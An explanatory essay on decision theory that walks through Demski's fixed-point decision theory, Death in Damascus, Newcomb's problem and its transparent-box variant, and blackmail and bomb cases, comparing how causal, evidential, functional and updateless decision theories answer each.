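In Demski's *FixDT*, short for "fixed-point decision theory", an agent acts by predicting itself. The agent starts with a theory of how the world responds to its beliefs, which serves as a response function. It considers only beliefs that would be correct if it held them, and adopts the one with the best expected result. Demski credits much of the idea to Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat.

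Suppose engineers connect the program's hand to its credence that it will take the ten. The hand takes the ten if that credence is above 50% and the five otherwise. Credences of 0% and 100% are then both correct, and the program chooses 100% because ten dollars is better than five. The theory requires a continuous response, so the jump at 50% must become a steep slope. This adds a third fixed point near 50%, which the program has no reason to choose. As in Joyce's account, the program decides what to do by deciding what to believe, and it doesn't need to avoid predicting itself.

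Demski mainly worries that the program may be unable to learn which of its beliefs are self-fulfilling. Suppose it is unsure whether its hand works as described or whether its true chance of taking the ten is only half its credence that it will. It averages the two theories' predictions, weighted by its confidence in each. If the false theory has 70% of the weight, a credence of 100% no longer looks correct, because the average prediction is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%. The only remaining fixed point is 0%, so the program expects to take the five and does. Both theories predicted this, so the false one loses no weight, and the program can go on taking the five forever.

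If the two theories start with equal weight, the program can settle on a credence of about 67% that it will take the ten, and its hand takes the ten. The true theory gave this a probability of 100% and the false one 33%, so the true theory gains weight. Whether the program ever learns to take the ten therefore depends on what it believed at the start.

Demski expects an agent to be able to learn fixed points that attract nearby beliefs, as 10% and 90% did in the earlier bank example, but not ones that repel them. However, the best fixed point may repel them. *FixDT* describes a news network whose forecasts of bank runs keep turning out about 5% too low, so each honest correction leads to more runs. Its executives could tell reporters to publish figures 10% below their honest estimates. But these figures would no longer be real forecasts, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

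Engineers could instead build a hand that leans towards the better bill whatever the program believes, which would make the right belief easier to learn. But the hand would then need to work out which bill was better, so it would be making the decision itself.

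## Can an agent make a situation impossible by how it would respond to it?

The program with the mechanical hand acted on its own prediction of what it would take. Others can also predict an agent, for instance by running a copy of its code, and then decide which situations to put it in. If a gang demands protection money only from shopkeepers it expects to pay, a shopkeeper who would refuse may never face the demand. Philosophers disagree about whether she should still refuse if the gang misjudges her and demands money anyway.

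### Death in Damascus

In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularised a puzzle about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death tells him it will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death there, because Death had expected him there. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) turns this into a decision problem. Death predicts perfectly and writes each appointment in a book. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to the man, and the journey costs him $1,000.

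*Causal decision theory* evaluates each option by what it would cause. The man can't change the book, so he asks which city it probably lists. Whichever city he expects to choose, the other looks better, as happened to the man avoiding his colleague at a café.

Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius proposed that such deliberation should end in a balanced state, in which neither option looks better than the other. If his credence that he will stay is p, he also thinks Death will be in Damascus with probability p. The options balance when

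1,000,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000 × p − 1,000,

which gives p = 50.05%. He might then choose by a method that looks random to him, but Death can predict that too. Not every problem has a balanced state, as the philosopher Schwarz points out in *Decision problems without equilibria*, and he is unsure what an agent should do without one.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that the man in the balanced state acts as if he had an even chance of surviving, though he knows that Death will find him. Suppose someone offers to sell him a coin for $1, and Death can't predict its tosses. Letting the coin decide would give him a real 50% chance of survival. But he already values each option at $499,500, and he calculates the same value for using the coin, so he doesn't buy it.

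*Evidential decision theory* evaluates each option by what the agent would expect if he learned that he had taken it. The man would expect to die in either city, so he stays and saves $1,000. No choice can prevent the meeting, because Death comes for him wherever he is.

### Boxes that depend on the response

In *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the contents are already fixed. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million.

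In Gary Drescher's version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. An agent who sees the million can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only the one with the million. Both theories now favour taking both, since the agent can see what is in the boxes and its choice gives no further evidence about them.

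But an agent who would take both boxes rarely sees the million. On average it gets 1% × $1,001,000 + 99% × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent who would leave the $1,000 if it saw the million, and take both boxes if it didn't, gets an average of 99% × $1,000,000 + 1% × $1,000 = $990,010.

Yudkowsky and Soares designed *functional decision theory* to favour the second agent. Under this theory, an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a particular answer. The predictor's model of the agent follows the same procedure, so the agent assumes the model would give the same answer, just as two working calculators give the same result for the same sum. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000, even when it can see the million.

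They compare this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue him only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. A hitchhiker who wouldn't pay in the city will probably never get there. Some philosophers think that he should pay but that an agent should take both transparent boxes, although Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have the same structure.

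The agent has more influence if its response to an empty box also counts. Suppose a perfect predictor must fill the second box if the agent will then take only that box, and leave it empty if the agent will then take both. The agent's policy determines what the predictor can do without making a mistake.

| If the box is full, the agent takes | If the box is empty, the agent takes | The predictor can |
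|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Only fill it |
| One box | Both boxes | Fill it or leave it empty |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Only leave it empty |
| Both boxes | One box | Do neither |

An agent who would take only the empty box makes it impossible for a perfect predictor to leave that box empty. The agent always finds the million there, so it never has to leave with nothing.

The agent in the last row is a counterpredictive device. Demski and Garrabrant note that this makes the scenario impossible to set up unless the predictor can make mistakes or keeps its prediction hidden. In the second row, the predictor can choose the agent's outcome, but only because the agent's policy allows both.

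### A blackmail letter

Suppose a blackmailer has damaging information about a politician and will write to her only if he predicts she will pay. Paying costs her $1,000. If she receives a letter and refuses, he publishes the information, which costs her $10,000. His predictions are right with probability r.

If her policy is to pay, she receives a letter with probability r and loses 1,000r on average. If her policy is to refuse, she receives one only when he is wrong, and loses 10,000(1 − r). Refusing is therefore the better policy when

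10,000(1 − r) < 1,000r,

or when r is above 10/11, about 91%. If he is right 99% of the time, a payer loses $990 on average and a refuser $100. If he is right 80% of the time, a payer loses $800 and a refuser $2,000.

Now suppose she has received a letter. A causal decision theorist pays, because paying causes a loss of $1,000 and refusing causes a loss of $10,000. An evidential decision theorist also pays, because once the letter has come, learning that she had paid would lead her to expect a smaller loss. A functional decision theorist compares the averages for the two policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she refuses, because the same procedure that leads her to refuse would usually have kept the letter from arriving.

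Functional decision theory doesn't always recommend refusing to pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, publication costs $1,000,000, and a functional decision theorist refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly writes to fewer than one in 1,000 refusers. Refusing also helps only if the letter depends on the prediction. Suppose publication costs $10,000 and paying costs $1,000, and that one blackmailer in five writes to everyone while the rest predict correctly 99% of the time. A refuser then receives a letter in about 21% of cases and loses $2,080 on average, while a payer loses $992. At these costs, refusing is better only if it makes a letter less than a tenth as likely.

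Evidential and functional decision theory recommend different actions in another case from Yudkowsky and Soares. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Given the letter, paying would prove that the house is free of termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays.

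But her choice doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, payers and refusers both lose an average of $10,000 to them, and payers also lose an average of $990 to the predictor. Being someone who would pay makes it impossible to receive this letter in an infested house, but it doesn't make an infestation any less likely. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay.

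### Whether it is too late to refuse

Critics object that once the letter has come, refusing can't prevent it from coming. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. She knows she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone else. He thinks she should obviously pay: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

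*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a starker case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because a simulation showed that the agent would take the right one. If the simulation had shown the agent taking the left box, the predictor would have left that box empty. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

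On MacAskill's reading, functional decision theory tells the agent to take the left box. A policy of taking it saves $100 in almost every case, so it does better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

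Abram Demski replied that the agent should evaluate policies by their expected results before it knows which situation it will face. On this view, someone who sees the bomb and calls the policy irrational is like a gambler who loses a bet with excellent odds and then calls the bet a mistake. This approach, called *updateless decision theory*, still allows agents to use what they learn. MacAskill asks about someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has found that she prefers hummus. Even by her original beliefs, the best policy is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer.

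Demski and Garrabrant's card game makes a similar case without a superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows low cards and hides high ones, she loses nothing on a low card and $1 on a high one, because Bob knows that a hidden card is high. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she always loses 25 cents. Before the draw, she would want to commit to hiding every card, but once she is holding a low card, she could save 25 cents by showing it.

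Schwarz accepts that people who refuse to pay blackmailers can do better on average, because blackmailers leave them alone. But among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better. He admits that neither side can prove from neutral premises which comparison to use in judging what is rational. MacAskill suggests evaluating people and acts separately, so that it can be right to become someone who refuses blackmail and still wrong to refuse. Schwarz, in *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, likewise describes a plan that is best as a whole but includes steps that don't maximise expected utility.

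Causal decision theorists can therefore endorse binding oneself to refuse before the blackmailer makes his prediction. Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that someone who has done this makes no decision when the time comes, because she is only carrying out a plan. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if binding oneself is rational, acting as though one had done so should be rational too. An agent that acts this way doesn't need to bind itself first, and it can handle situations that nobody foresaw. But an agent can evaluate a policy in advance only if its original beliefs covered the situation, which Demski and Garrabrant consider a serious difficulty for any agent smaller than its world.

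The best policy also depends on which predictors an agent will meet. In Schwarz's "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Those people leave with $1,001,000, while people who would take only one box leave with $1,000. A reader replied that people often reward trustworthiness but rarely punish it. That seems right, but the case for refusing then depends on facts about the world.

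Schwarz also points out that people can resist blackmail without a new decision theory. If the politician's pride makes giving in feel as bad as losing another $9,500, paying costs her the equivalent of $10,500, while refusing costs $10,000. A causal decision theorist with that much pride would refuse, and a blackmailer who knew this wouldn't write to her.

It is also unclear when a prediction depends on an agent's decision procedure in the way functional decision theory requires. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only whether someone is Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box. This predictor isn't modelling anyone's reasoning, so functional decision theory would probably treat the match between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and favour taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what depends on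 a decision procedure. A blackmailer who chose victims by income would be no less likely to write to someone who would refuse to pay, but many real blackmailers would combine facts like income with a guess about how the victim thinks.

### Seeing what should not have happened

Suppose the politician has resolved to refuse, but the blackmailer, who predicts correctly 99% of the time, sends her a letter anyway. If she is certain she will refuse, she should conclude that he made a mistake, as he does with one refuser in a hundred.

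If she is less certain, the letter is evidence that she has misjudged herself. Suppose she was 90% confident that she would refuse. The chance that she would refuse and receives a letter is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the chance that she would pay and receives one is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. Once the letter arrives, the probability that she will pay is 0.099/0.108, or about 92%. If she had been 99.9% confident, it would be about 9%.

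This doesn't give her a reason to pay. If she pays because the letter suggests that she will, her belief in the blackmailer's forecast makes it come true. If the predictor were perfect, the letter would prove that she won't refuse, as a comment on Schwarz's post points out. The commenter adds that knowing this doesn't by itself stop her from refusing. But if she did refuse, the predictor wouldn't be perfect.

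She might also be the blackmailer's simulation of her. Suppose he predicts people by simulating them opening a letter, and the simulations have experiences just like a real person's. For every 100 refusers, 100 simulated people and one real person open letters. If she gives herself a 100 in 101 chance of being simulated, and cares about what happens to the real politician, even causal decision theory favours refusing. Refusing costs less than $200 on average, mostly because she might be the real one or the blackmailer might write anyway. Paying costs at least $990, because a simulation that pays causes him to send a real letter.

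This argument fails if the blackmailer predicts without creating a conscious simulation. It also depends on what the agent cares about. A reply to MacAskill notes that an agent who cares only about its own experiences should avoid the bomb. If it is simulated, its choice won't affect it because the simulation is about to end, and if it is real, taking the left box will kill it.

According to the same reply, what the agent should do depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the predictor simulated someone looking at an empty left box, the real agent's response to a bomb did not affect the prediction. Seeing a bomb then shows that the predictor made a mistake, and the agent can take the right box while keeping its policy of taking the left box when it is empty.

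The agent may also have been misinformed about the predictor. Suppose it thinks the chance of this is one in a billion, and that half of the false stories also come with a bomb in the left box. If its policy is to take the left box, it will see a bomb there about 500 trillion times as often because the story is false as because the predictor made a mistake. An agent who saw the bomb would therefore be almost certain that the story was false. But if it values its life at $10 million, the risk of a false story adds only half a cent to the average cost of the policy, which saves $100. Judged in advance, taking the left box is still the better policy unless the agent's original doubt was greater than about one in 50,000. Most people would surely doubt such a story more than that, so their reluctance to take the box with the bomb is compatible with evaluating policies in advance.
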